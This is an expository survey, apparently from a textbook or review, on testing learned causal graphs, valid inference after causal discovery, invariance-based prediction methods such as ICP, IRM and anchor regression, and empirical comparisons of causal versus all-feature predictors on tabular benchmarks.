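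**Leave-one-variable-out prediction.** In *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*, Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2025) hide the relation between two variables, predict it from the learned graphs and compare the prediction with the data. Suppose an algorithm learns X → Z from data without Y, and Z → Y from data without X. The only DAG compatible with both is X → Z → Y, so X and Y should be independent given Z. If the relations are linear, with correlations of 0.6 between X and Z and 0.8 between Z and Y, the predicted correlation between X and Y is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Without the graph, those two correlations would allow any value between 0 and 0.96.

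Suppose that only 0.3 of the correlation between Z and Y is an effect of Z, and the other 0.5 comes from a hidden cause that the algorithm overlooked. The actual correlation between X and Y is then 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the prediction is clearly wrong. But if the hidden cause affects X and Z instead, the prediction is exactly right, however much of their correlation the hidden cause produces. The permutation test also fails to detect a hidden cause in this position, at the start of a chain.

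With more variables, the method looks for pairs that the learned graphs show to be unconnected. It predicts Y from the direct causes of both variables and then relates these predictions to X. This does not work for every pair. For example, the graph Z → X → Y looks the same in the two smaller data sets as X ← Z → Y. Schkoda and colleagues average the error over the pairs where prediction is possible and compare it with the error of a method that uses no causal information. This comparison gives a criterion for rejecting the algorithm's result. In their simulations, more accurate graphs tended to predict better.

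**Outlier events.** *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) tests a graph using only one unusual event, plus enough ordinary data to know what is normal. Suppose a fault in service A causes a delay normally seen once in a million observations, and service B has a delay normally seen once in a thousand. If A affects B, B's delay may be ordinary given A's. But if the graph contains only an arrow from B to A, nothing in it explains why B was slow, so the p-value for this graph is 0.001.

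More generally, if the graph is correct, every variable except the one where the fault began should have an ordinary value given its direct causes. For each of these variables, we calculate the probability pᵢ of a value at least as extreme, and add up the scores −log pᵢ to get a total S. With L variables, the p-value for the whole graph is

e^(−S) × (1 + S + S²/2! + … + S^(L−1)/(L−1)!)

For instance, if three variables have probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.02, S is 9.21 and the p-value is 0.005, although none of the three values would be very surprising by itself.

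The test can detect two kinds of mistake. In the first, the graph shows no causes for an affected variable, or only causes that the fault did not reach. In the second, the graph shows one of the variable's effects as its cause. The second mistake is detectable because an outlier usually weakens as it spreads, so a reversed arrow would imply that a weak outlier caused a strong one. The researcher has to know where the fault began, or at least the maximum number of places it could have begun. Choosing an event because its values were extreme and then testing the graph on the same values would bias the result.

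In the outlier tests, the null hypothesis is that the graph is correct, which is usually what researchers want to test. Orchard and colleagues applied both these tests and the permutation test to PetShop, a cloud data set, again using reversed calls as the causal graph. The permutation test found the graph better than random in every scenario. The outlier tests rejected the graph more often than chance would explain, and under heavy traffic they did so for almost every fault. So the reversed calls probably capture only part of the causal structure. On light measurements from the Causal Chambers, where physics supports the graph, none of the outlier tests rejected it more often than the significance level allows.

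A fault resembles an intervention, so it can sometimes expose a hidden cause that leaves all the independences intact. In the earlier example, X and Y have a correlation of 0.8, but only 0.3 of it is an effect of X. If a fault pushes X to 5 standard deviations above its mean, the graph X → Y predicts that Y will be about 4 standard deviations above its mean, but Y will be only about 1.5 above on average. One of the tests could detect this because it compares the whole distribution of scores with the expected one. The others, including the sum of scores above, detect only values more extreme than predicted, so they would miss it.

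### Confidence intervals for a learned graph

A graph that passes these tests can still lead to invalid confidence intervals if the researcher learned it from the same data used to estimate the effects. *Valid Inference after Causal Discovery* (2022) calls this "double dipping". Suppose there are 20 possible causes of Y and none has any effect. An algorithm that keeps those with a significant association at the 5% level will keep one on average. The usual 95% interval for the effect of any variable it keeps will always exclude zero, because the algorithm keeps only variables whose estimates are far from zero.

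*The Price of Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) corrects for this by accounting for the selection. In the example, we only see estimates that are more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. An estimate of 2.1 standard errors has an ordinary p-value of 0.036, but 71% (0.036 / 0.05) of the estimates that pass the cutoff by chance are at least as far from zero, so it is hardly any evidence of an effect. For FCI with Gaussian data, Guo and colleagues work out which results would have led the algorithm to make the same decisions, and calculate the interval from a normal distribution restricted to those results.

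When the noise variance is known, the corrected interval has exactly the right coverage if the treatment and the adjustment variables include the outcome's Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the outcome independent of all the others once we condition on it. Otherwise the coverage is only approximate. The error is small in sparse graphs, but a larger sample does not remove it.

A simpler remedy is to learn the graph from one part of the data and estimate the effect from the rest. Guo and colleagues show that about n^(3/4) of the n observations can be enough for learning the graph. With 10,000 observations, that is about 1,000 for the graph and 9,000 for the estimate, so the interval would be about 5% wider than if the graph had been known.

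Neither remedy corrects a wrong graph. Suppose that C is a recorded common cause of X and Y, with a correlation of 0.9 with X and a direct effect of 0.1 on Y. X has no effect on Y, the noise in Y has variance 1, and there are 1,000 observations. A test at the 5% level will miss the arrow from C to Y in about 72% of samples. If the researcher then leaves C out of the regression, the estimated effect of X centers on 0.09 instead of zero, and the 95% interval contains the true value only 19% of the time. Splitting the data would not help, because the regression would still omit C and the estimate would still center on 0.09. The corrected intervals of Guo and colleagues also cover the true effect only if the learned graph gives a valid set of adjustment variables.

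Chang, Guo and Malinsky (2024), in *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery*, address this second problem. They repeat the discovery step many times with resampled results and screen the resulting graphs, so the interval does not depend on a single graph. For any fixed distribution, their intervals reach the right coverage of the true effect as the sample grows. But the sample size required depends on the unknown distribution, as it does for the tests that Robins and colleagues studied.

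In *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, Zhao (2026) studies the length needed to guarantee coverage for every distribution in a class of linear Gaussian models that includes near-cancellations and weak arrows. The required length depends on which arrow is weak. Suppose X has a direct effect of 0.3 on Y, X and Z have a correlation of 0.5, and Z has an effect of 0.6 on Y. If Z is a confounder, the total effect of X is 0.3. If Z lies on the path from X to Y, the total effect is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Another variable W that affects X can distinguish the two cases, because W and Z are independent in the first but not in the second.

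If the arrow from W to X is very weak, the data cannot distinguish the two cases, and an interval guaranteed to cover the true effect has to include both 0.3 and 0.6. Zhao calls this arrow malignant. The interval stays at least 0.3 long even as the sample grows, whereas an interval based on the known graph would keep shrinking. If the correlation between X and Z is only 0.02, the possible effects are 0.3 and 0.312, so not knowing the direction of the arrow between them hardly matters, and Zhao calls it benign. Among all graphs with five variables, about 97% of benign arrows add nothing to the length of the interval in large samples.

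Much of the extra length in the malignant case comes from requiring a single interval. The researcher could instead report one short interval around 0.3 and another around 0.6. Zhao proves that the union of the intervals from all candidate graphs covers the true effect with at least the stated probability, and that its total length is within a constant factor of the length of the interval for the known graph. The guarantee requires the true graph to be among the candidates, which are all DAGs over the recorded variables, so it does not extend to hidden confounding.

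## Predictors meant to hold in every environment

Predicting Y in new environments does not require the whole graph, because the direct causes of Y can be enough. Several methods compare environments to find a predictor that should work in all of them, and most of these methods do not learn a graph.

### The worst-case guarantee

Suppose the data include all direct causes of Y, Y is a function of them plus independent noise, and environments differ only through interventions on other variables. The best prediction from the direct causes then has the same mean squared error in every environment, equal to the variance of the noise. In one possible environment, an intervention sets all the remaining features at random. Those features contain no information about Y there, so no predictor can have an error below the variance of the noise. Therefore, no predictor has a smaller worst-case error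 than the best one that uses the direct causes.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate this with the chain X₁ → Y → X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

If σ² is 10, least squares on both features gives the prediction 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂. It almost ignores the cause, because X₂ is nearly a copy of Y. Now suppose that in a new environment X₂ has the same variance as before but takes random values:

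| Predictor | Error in training | Error when X₂ is random |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 10 | 10 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.9 | 35.6 |
| Always the mean of Y | 20 | 20 |

The guarantee concerns only the worst case. Someone with good reason to think that X₂ will keep tracking Y accepts a much larger error by leaving it out, 10 instead of 0.9.

### What a hidden cause does to the guarantee

If X and Y again have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear prediction of Y is 0.8X, with a mean squared error of 0.36. In the new environment, somebody randomizes X and keeps its variance at 1. If X causes Y and there is no hidden cause, the error stays at 0.36. If a hidden cause accounts for the whole correlation, Y is now independent of X, and the error rises to 1 + 0.8² = 1.64.

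The four models that fitted this correlation earlier give:

| Effect of X on Y | Error of 0.8X in training | Error of 0.8X after randomizing X | Error of always predicting the mean after randomizing X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 1.64 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.36 | 1.98 | 1.18 |

In the last three rows, ignoring X would have been better. Testing the predictor on held-out data from the original environment would not have revealed this, because the four models produce identical data there. If the new environment had not changed the mechanism of X, the error would have stayed at 0.36 in every row.

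### Invariant causal prediction

With data from more than one environment, researchers can search for the direct causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed the following procedure, mainly for linear models:

1. Take every possible set of features, including the empty set. Regress Y on each set and test whether the coefficients and the variance of the residuals are the same in all environments.
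2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Report the features that belong to every set that passed.

If the assumptions hold, the true set of direct causes passes a test at the 5% level at least 95% of the time. Whenever it passes, every reported feature is a direct cause, so the chance of reporting any other feature is at most 5%. The researcher does not need to assume faithfulness or know which variables the interventions affected. One practical limit is the number of sets to test, about a million for 20 features.

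In the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, now with a variance of 1 for every noise term, the result depends on how the environments differ:

| What differs | Sets that pass | Reported causes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of X₁ | {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} | X₁ |
| Noise in X₂ | the empty set and {X₁} | none |
| Both | {X₁} | X₁ |

In the first row, the set {X₁, X₂} passes although X₂ is an effect. A predictor that used both features would look invariant in the training environments but would fail if the mechanism of X₂ changed later. Taking the intersection removes X₂.

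The second row shows why an empty result is not evidence that Y has no causes. X₁ was not changed, so Y had the same distribution in both environments and the empty set of features passed. The result can also be empty because the samples are too small to reject wrong sets, or because two sets with no common member both pass. With a single environment, the result is always empty, apart from chance errors.

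Rejecting every set is more informative. The true set fails at most 5% of the time, so if all sets fail, one of the assumptions is probably false. Suppose we have the original data on X and Y and a second environment in which somebody randomized X and doubled its variance. The four models are then no longer indistinguishable:

| Effect of X on Y | Slope of Y on X in each environment | Variance of Y in each environment | Sets that pass |
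|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 1 and 1.64 | {X} |
| 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.3 | 1 and 0.79 | none |
| 0 | 0.8 and 0 | 1 and 1 | the empty set |
| −0.1 | 0.8 and −0.1 | 1 and 1.19 | none |

When a hidden cause distorts a real effect, every set of predictors fails. FCI could not detect this distortion with two variables. But the failure does not show that a hidden cause is responsible, because an intervention on Y itself or a curved relationship could also produce it. Several things could likewise trigger the confounding test across hospitals.

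A hidden cause can also go undetected. Suppose Z affects X, X affects Y, and a hidden cause affects both X and Y. If only the variance of Z differs between environments, the sets {Z} and {X, Z} pass, while {X} and the empty set fail. The procedure then reports Z as a direct cause of Y, although Z affects Y only through X.

### Finding direct causes when some are hidden

Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, identify which hidden variables break invariance. Invariance still holds if a hidden variable lies between X and Y, and X then counts as a direct cause of Y. It also holds if the hidden variable affects Y but none of Y's recorded direct causes, because it then only adds to the noise. Both cases require that nobody intervenes on the hidden variable.

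When a hidden variable affects both Y and one of its recorded direct causes, the coefficients in the equation for Y and the distribution of its noise are still the same in every environment. But the noise is correlated with the cause, so ordinary regression does not find those coefficients. Borriero and colleagues therefore need an instrumental variable for each confounded cause, one that affects Y only through that cause. They test whether the variances and covariances of the residuals agree across environments. Among the sets that pass, they choose the one with the best score for fit and simplicity instead of taking their intersection.

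The simulation had two outcomes, eight features and five hidden variables, with 1,000 observations and two environments. The version with instruments found the correct set of causes in 92% of 50 repetitions, compared with 18% for the version that ignores confounding. The first version had a large advantage because its inputs specified which effects might be confounded and included valid instruments.

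Their application to the protein data of Sachs and colleagues is less convincing. For the proteins P38 and Erk, the method without instruments selected Jnk, PKC and Akt as causes. With Jnk hidden, the set of PKC and Akt failed the test, as it should if Jnk is a confounder. The same set passed when four other molecules were used as instruments for PKC. But the Erk1 experiment suggests that Akt is an effect of Erk, not a cause. Also, one of the instruments, Mek, is an effect of PKC in the 2005 graph, but an instrument has to be a cause. So a set of features can pass a test of invariance between two environments without being the set of causes.

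### Invariant risk minimization and the colored digits

Testing every set of features makes little sense for images, where the features are pixels and no single pixel causes the label. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train a network to compute its own features. They look for a representation of the input such that the same final classifier is the best one in every training environment. The practical version minimizes

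Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the network's prediction and Rₑ is its average error in environment e. The multiplier w scales all predictions. If rescaling them would reduce the error in some environment, the slope of that error with respect to w is not zero, and training adds a penalty weighted by λ. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM).

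The main experiment uses handwritten digits. The label indicates whether the digit is below 5, but the researchers flipped it at random in 25% of cases. They then colored each digit red or green, so that the color matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Color therefore predicts the label better than shape does during training, but its accuracy changes between environments, while shape is 75% accurate in all of them.

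A simplified example of the penalty codes shape, color and label as +1 or −1 and uses squared error. The best prediction from shape is 0.5 times the shape in both environments, so its penalty is zero. The best prediction from color is 0.6 times the color in one environment and 0.8 times in the other. A compromise of 0.7 has slopes of 0.14 and −0.14, so its penalty, the sum of their squares, is about 0.04. The total error over both environments is 1.02 with this color predictor and 1.50 with shape, so the method prefers shape only if λ is above about 12.

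The networks had the following accuracies:

| Training method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without color | 75% | 75% |

The network trained by ERM relied mostly on color and did far worse than guessing once the relation between color and label reversed. The penalty removed most of this reliance without anyone specifying that color was the problem.

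Other experiments with colored digits went less well. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used the original code on a different version of the task, and the method never did better than ERM, although training on gray images worked perfectly. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the practical penalty failed most clearly on versions of the task in which the color, not the shape, has the stable relation to the label.

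### When a false invariance fits the training environments

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across enough sufficiently different training environments extends to all environments if everything is linear, but they had no such proof for nonlinear networks. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that the method can fail badly in both the linear and nonlinear cases, even with unlimited data from each environment.

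In their model, some hidden features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation between the label and the other features, called environmental features, changes across environments. In the linear case, the method finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its best solution uses environmental features and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

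An example with two environmental features and two environments shows why. Each feature has noise with variance 1. For a positive label, the features average 2 and 0 in one environment and 0 and 2 in the other. For a negative label, the signs reverse. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 2 for a positive label in both environments, so it looks invariant. In a new environment where the features average −2 and 0 for a positive label, the sum averages −2 and usually predicts the wrong label. Adding this environment to the training data would solve the problem, because no combination of the two features has the same relation to the label in all three environments. But photographs may have hundreds of environmental features, and data sets seldom come from hundreds of environments.

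For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features on inputs close to the training environments and uses them everywhere else. Almost all training inputs are close, so the penalty is nearly zero and the predictor looks like the ideal one. On inputs from a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like ERM, and it can be wrong almost every time if the relation between the environmental features and the label reverses. The construction proves that the penalty does not rule out such a predictor, though not that training would produce one. Several later variants of the penalty also fail to rule it out, including one that penalizes differences in error between environments.

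### Ordinary training as the baseline

For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested whether methods of this kind help on realistic image tasks. Both had worked on invariant risk minimization. They built DomainBed, a shared benchmark of seven data sets, and trained 45,900 networks with nine methods, including ERM. In each test, they held out one environment, such as sketches or photographs, and trained on the others. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method in each test, and repeated the whole study three times.

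They concluded that carefully implemented ERM was as good as the best methods on all the data sets. It also beat the best earlier published averages on four of them:

| Data set | Best earlier result | ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Part of this lead probably comes from better engineering. For the photographs and drawings, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier studies and randomly altered the training images, for instance by cropping them. The comparison among their nine methods is fairer because all of them had these advantages.

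The tasks also favored ERM. In every data set except the colored digits, a new environment changes how the images look but probably not which label is right for an image. If so, a predictor that learns the right labels is already invariant, and a penalty has little to remove. Arjovsky and colleagues had predicted this for labels that people assign by looking at the image.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that many studies did not explain how they chose settings such as λ. This choice can cancel the method's benefit. On the colored digits, choosing the network with the highest accuracy on held-out training data would favor the one with 87.4% over the one with 70.8%. Choosing by accuracy in the test environment would avoid this, but then the test environment is no longer new. A third option is to hold out one training environment at a time, which assumes that the new environment will differ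 from the training environments in the way they differ from one another.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that the penalties are at fault because they raise the training error so much that accuracy suffers in both old and new environments. It proposes minimizing the penalty only among networks that already fit the training data as well as possible, and reports supporting results on most problems. But on the colored digits, the best network that ignores color has a training accuracy of 75%, well below what a network that uses color can reach, so this rule would exclude it. The method suits tasks where accuracy and invariance do not conflict. ERM has also remained hard to beat on tabular data, where researchers can choose the causal features by hand.

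### A compromise for shifts of limited size

The worst-case guarantee covers interventions of any size, and most real shifts are smaller. Borriero and colleagues mention methods that aim at robust prediction instead of finding causes, among them the 2021 work of Rothenhäusler and others on anchor regression. An anchor is a recorded variable that stands for the source of the shifts, such as the hospital or the year. The method divides the prediction error into the part that the anchor can predict and the rest, and minimizes

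mean square of the rest + γ × mean square of the part the anchor predicts

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ makes the errors depend less on the anchor, but the predictions become somewhat less accurate on the training data.

Suppose A is the anchor and U a hidden cause, and

X = A + U + noise

Y = X + U + noise

with variance 1 for A, U and each noise term. The causal coefficient of X is 1. Least squares gives 1.33 because of the hidden cause, and anchor regression gives 1 + 1/(2 + γ), which is 1.08 for γ = 10. The table shows the errors when A has a mean square of 1, as in training, and when it is larger:

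| Coefficient | A as in training | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (1.33) | 1.67 | 2.67 | 12.67 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 (1.08) | 1.85 | 1.92 | 2.54 |
| Causal (1) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The causal coefficient is the worst choice if nothing changes and the best if the shift is enormous. For shifts of up to γ times the mean square seen in training, anchor regression has the smallest worst-case error of any linear predictor from X, here even with a hidden cause. This guarantee requires a linear model and shifts that come through the anchor. No value of γ would help if the effect of U on Y changed in the new environment. The researcher also has to choose γ based on how large they expect future shifts to be, because the training data contain no information about that.

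### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

The argument so far has been that causal predictors are robust if the causal model is right. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a kind of converse, which is the strongest theoretical argument for causal models in this area. An agent that makes good decisions under a rich enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, regardless of how it was trained.

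The agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff. Its regret is the best possible expected payoff minus its own expected payoff. If the agent has zero regret under all the shifts considered, its decisions determine the whole graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the payoff, including variables it never observes.

The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its guess. Suppose the agent guesses whether Y is 0 or 1 and earns 1 for a correct guess. Somebody sets X to 1, which makes Y = 1 with probability 0.8, so the agent guesses 1. If somebody instead sets Y to 0 with probability q, the probability of Y = 1 falls to 0.8(1 − q), and the best guess switches to 0 when q exceeds 0.375. An observer who sees the switch at 0.375 can calculate 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8, which is the probability of Y = 1 under do(X=1). Repeating this with X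 set to 0 shows whether X affects Y.

An agent whose regret can be as large as 0.1 may switch anywhere between q = 0.31 and q = 0.44, so the observer can only place the probability between 0.73 and 0.89. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regret the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, and that the model may be missing weak arrows.

The theorem has several conditions:

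- The shifts include every mixture of local interventions, which change a variable's value by a rule that ignores the other variables. They may act on any variable in the environment, hidden ones included.
- The environment's variables include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them.
- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff, except by being a decision. Prediction tasks meet this condition, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that extends the result to tasks that do not.
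- The best decision depends on the distribution of the environment.
- The result holds for almost all environments, leaving out some with finely tuned probabilities.

The agent may also know which shift has occurred. Allowing this makes the result stronger, because an agent that copes with unknown shifts could also cope with known ones.

None of this shows that a particular learned graph is safe to use. The theorem assumes an agent is already robust and concludes that it has a causal model. A researcher with a learned graph would need the converse, that having a causal model is enough for robustness. Richens and Everitt prove this too, but only for a model that is approximately correct and includes all common causes. Testing a few new environments wouldn't establish the robustness the theorem assumes, which requires good decisions under interventions on every variable.

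Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. The theorem therefore also limits what training can achieve. For example, an agent may have seen only X and Y, with a correlation of 0.8, before learning that somebody will randomize X. Its best prediction of Y is then 0.8X if X causes Y, and zero if a hidden cause accounts for the correlation. Predicting 0.4X adds 0.16 to the smallest possible squared error in either case, and any other multiple of X adds more in one of them.

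## Causal features against all features in sixteen prediction tasks

The researchers knew which feature of the colored digits would fail in the new environment because they had made it fail. Nobody knows this in advance for a survey or a hospital record, and a common recommendation is to keep only the causes of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tried this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data and found no task in which it helped.

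### How the features were sorted

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set has several domains, and the models train on some of them and then make predictions in another. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner to sort the features of each task into groups:

- **Causal** features almost certainly affect the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them.
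- **Arguably causal** features include all the causal ones, plus any that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them.
- **Anti-causal** features are almost certainly effects of the outcome, and it is hard to argue that they affect it.

In the diabetes task, a model predicts whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the domains are racial groups. The four causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise and mental health are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people live and feel. The anti-causal features include high blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke and health insurance, which people with diabetes have more reason to buy.

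Some of these decisions are debatable. For example, a diagnosis can persuade a smoker to quit, so being a former smoker could also be partly an effect of the diagnosis. Nastl and Hardt expected that they had made some mistakes and later tested how much these mattered.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | 28 | 25 | 12 | – |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
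| Public health coverage | 19 | 16 | 8 | – |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Hypertension | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| College scorecard | 118 | 34 | 11 | – |
| ASSISTments (school exercises) | 15 | 13 | 9 | – |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 | – |
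| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 | – |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 | – |
| Use of medical care | 218 | 129 | 20 | – |
| Poverty | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |

The causal groups are often tiny: in the two intensive-care tasks, they contain only five of 7,491 features. Comparing causal features with all features therefore also means comparing a small set of features with a much larger one.

For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted decision trees, several kinds of neural network and methods designed to be robust to new domains. They tuned each method in 50 trials, using only data from the training domains. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results and another 460,000 for the robustness checks.

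### All features came out ahead

In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new one, up to error bars. The models with arguably causal features did at least as well as those with causal features in all 16, also up to error bars. In some tasks the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The accuracy loss in a new domain was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in 7 of the 16 tasks. Causal features had a clearly smaller loss only for hospital mortality, because the model using them predicted the more common label for everybody.

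In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features did essentially the same as a model that always predicts the more common label. So their loss of accuracy in a new domain is weak evidence about whether causal relationships are stable. If 80% of people have that label in the training domains and 75% have it in the new one, always predicting it loses five percentage points of accuracy, whether or not the causal relationships changed.

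In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. This is surprising, because anti-causal features alone did no better than a constant prediction in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

Features that don't improve accuracy alone can improve it in combination. In an invented example, 12% of people have diabetes, and high blood pressure and a group of causal risk factors each triple the odds. A person with either one has a 29% probability of diabetes, so the best guess is still "no diabetes" and accuracy doesn't improve. If the two are independent given whether someone has diabetes, a person with both has a 55% probability, and the best guess changes. Accuracy is therefore a rather insensitive measure here, although Nastl and Hardt report that their findings also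 held for balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight.

### Methods that look for causes or invariance

Eight of the tasks had enough training domains for methods such as invariant risk minimization. None of these methods improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Their accuracy was usually between that of those models and that of standard models trained on the causal features. The methods might have found a similar set of features by themselves or simply predicted poorly.

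Causal discovery seldom returned any causes of the outcome:

| Algorithm | Tasks tried | Tasks with at least one cause found |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | 6 | 1 |
| PC | 14 | 4 |
| FCI | 14 | 1 |

The features it did return were mixed. For unemployment, PC selected a person's occupation, a plausible cause, and the number of weeks they had worked in the past year, more likely an effect. In all six cases where an algorithm returned any features, the arguably causal features did better. It is less surprising that most results were empty, since all three algorithms can return nothing even when the data include causes of the outcome.

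### The robustness checks and one odd exception

Nastl and Hardt tested whether a single mistake in sorting the features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time and added single features to the arguably causal group. Neither change altered the conclusion, with one exception, in the ASSISTments task. They then drew 500 random subsets of features for each task, and again only ASSISTments had subsets that significantly outperformed the full set.

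This second check covers a larger share of the possible subsets when a task has fewer features. Childhood lead exposure has seven features, which form only 127 subsets, so 500 draws would include nearly all of them. With 7,491 features, 500 subsets are a negligible share, and the check could easily miss a small, stable subset.

In the ASSISTments task, a model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly. All the subsets that did better left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. The skill clearly affects whether the answer is correct, so the one feature worth removing was among the best examples of a cause. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this. The new students may have learned the skills in a different order, so that a skill that was hard in the training domains was easy for them. Or the new domain may have included skills that were rare in training.

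Nastl and Hardt do not claim to have refuted the theory. The worst-case guarantee requires that the data include all direct causes of the outcome and that the mechanism producing the outcome stay the same. They argue that data like theirs are unlikely to meet these conditions. Social scientists, they note, rarely expect causal effects to be universal; smaller classes, for example, improved results much more in Tennessee than in California. The guarantee also covers arbitrarily large shifts, while each task tests only the shift that occurred. In their own simulations, causal features performed better only when the shift was strong.

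They also offer a reason why using all features might be best. On tabular data with relatively few features, standard models often come close to the best possible classifier, and if each domain is a reweighted version of the others, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is right if the weights depend only on the features, but the best prediction can change if they also depend on the label. In the earlier fever example, giving more weight to people who were ill raised the probability that a feverish person was ill from 8% to 69%, which changed the best guess from "not ill" to "ill".

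### Whether the causal features were stable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that Nastl and Hardt's study did not test the theory because the theory's conditions were not met. They looked at income, public health coverage and voting, three of the tasks in which causal features had fallen furthest behind. For each feature, the study's appendix shows the amount of concept shift, a change in how the outcome depends on recorded features.

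Nastl and Hardt had classified many of the features with the largest concept shifts as causal or arguably causal. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. In the public health coverage task, they included age, difficulty seeing, difficulty remembering and personal income. Many non-causal features had little or no concept shift. A model with all features could therefore use stable relationships that a model with only causal features could not.

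Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the features were either misclassified or affected by unmeasured confounders. But if the plots describe the relation between the outcome and one feature at a time, the same pattern could appear without either problem. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, and the average of X₂ is one unit higher in the new domain. Y is then one unit higher on average at every value of X₁. This looks like concept shift for X₁, although X₁ is a real cause and the equation for Y has not changed. The theory guarantees a stable relation only between the outcome and all of its direct causes together.

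The mechanism can also differ between domains. Race and place of birth may affect income partly through how employers treat people, which need not be the same everywhere. These features would then be causes of income whose effects do not carry over to a new domain.

To show when causal features do help, Machlanski and colleagues simulated data from

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. A regression on all features predicted better than a regression on x alone when s was still 1 in the test data, but worse when s was −1, which reversed the outcome's relation to r.

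The advantage does not require a complete reversal. If there is one feature r with b = 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1, the mean squared errors are:

| s in the test data | x only | x and r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 5 |

So leaving r out improves prediction once its relation to y has lost more than half its strength. Under a milder shift, the regression on both features predicts better, which agrees with Machlanski and colleagues' remark that a non-causal feature can remain useful until the shift is large.

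However, the simulation shows less about causes than it appears to. The feature r appears in the equation that generates y, so we can naturally read it as a second cause whose effect changes. If we had called r causal and x non-causal, the same numbers would show a causal predictor failing. The simulation shows that one should use stable features, and the sixteen tasks suggest that sorting features by whether they are causes is a poor way to find them.

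Machlanski and colleagues add that a cause recorded with a lot of noise may predict worse than an effect recorded accurately. In that case, even a correct list of causes would make a weak predictor.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy

A drop in accuracy alone does not show what changed. With labeled data from the new domain, we can split the drop into a part due to covariate shift, where the mix of cases changes, and a part due to concept shift. We first estimate how accurate the model would have been if only the mix of cases had changed, then attribute the remaining loss to concept shift.

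Suppose the only recorded feature is age group:

| | Share, old domain | Accuracy, old domain | Share, new domain | Accuracy, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Old | 20% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 84% | 100% | 70% |

If the mix of ages changed but the accuracy in each group stayed the same, the overall accuracy would be 75%. Covariate shift therefore accounts for 9 of the 14 points, and concept shift for the other 5.

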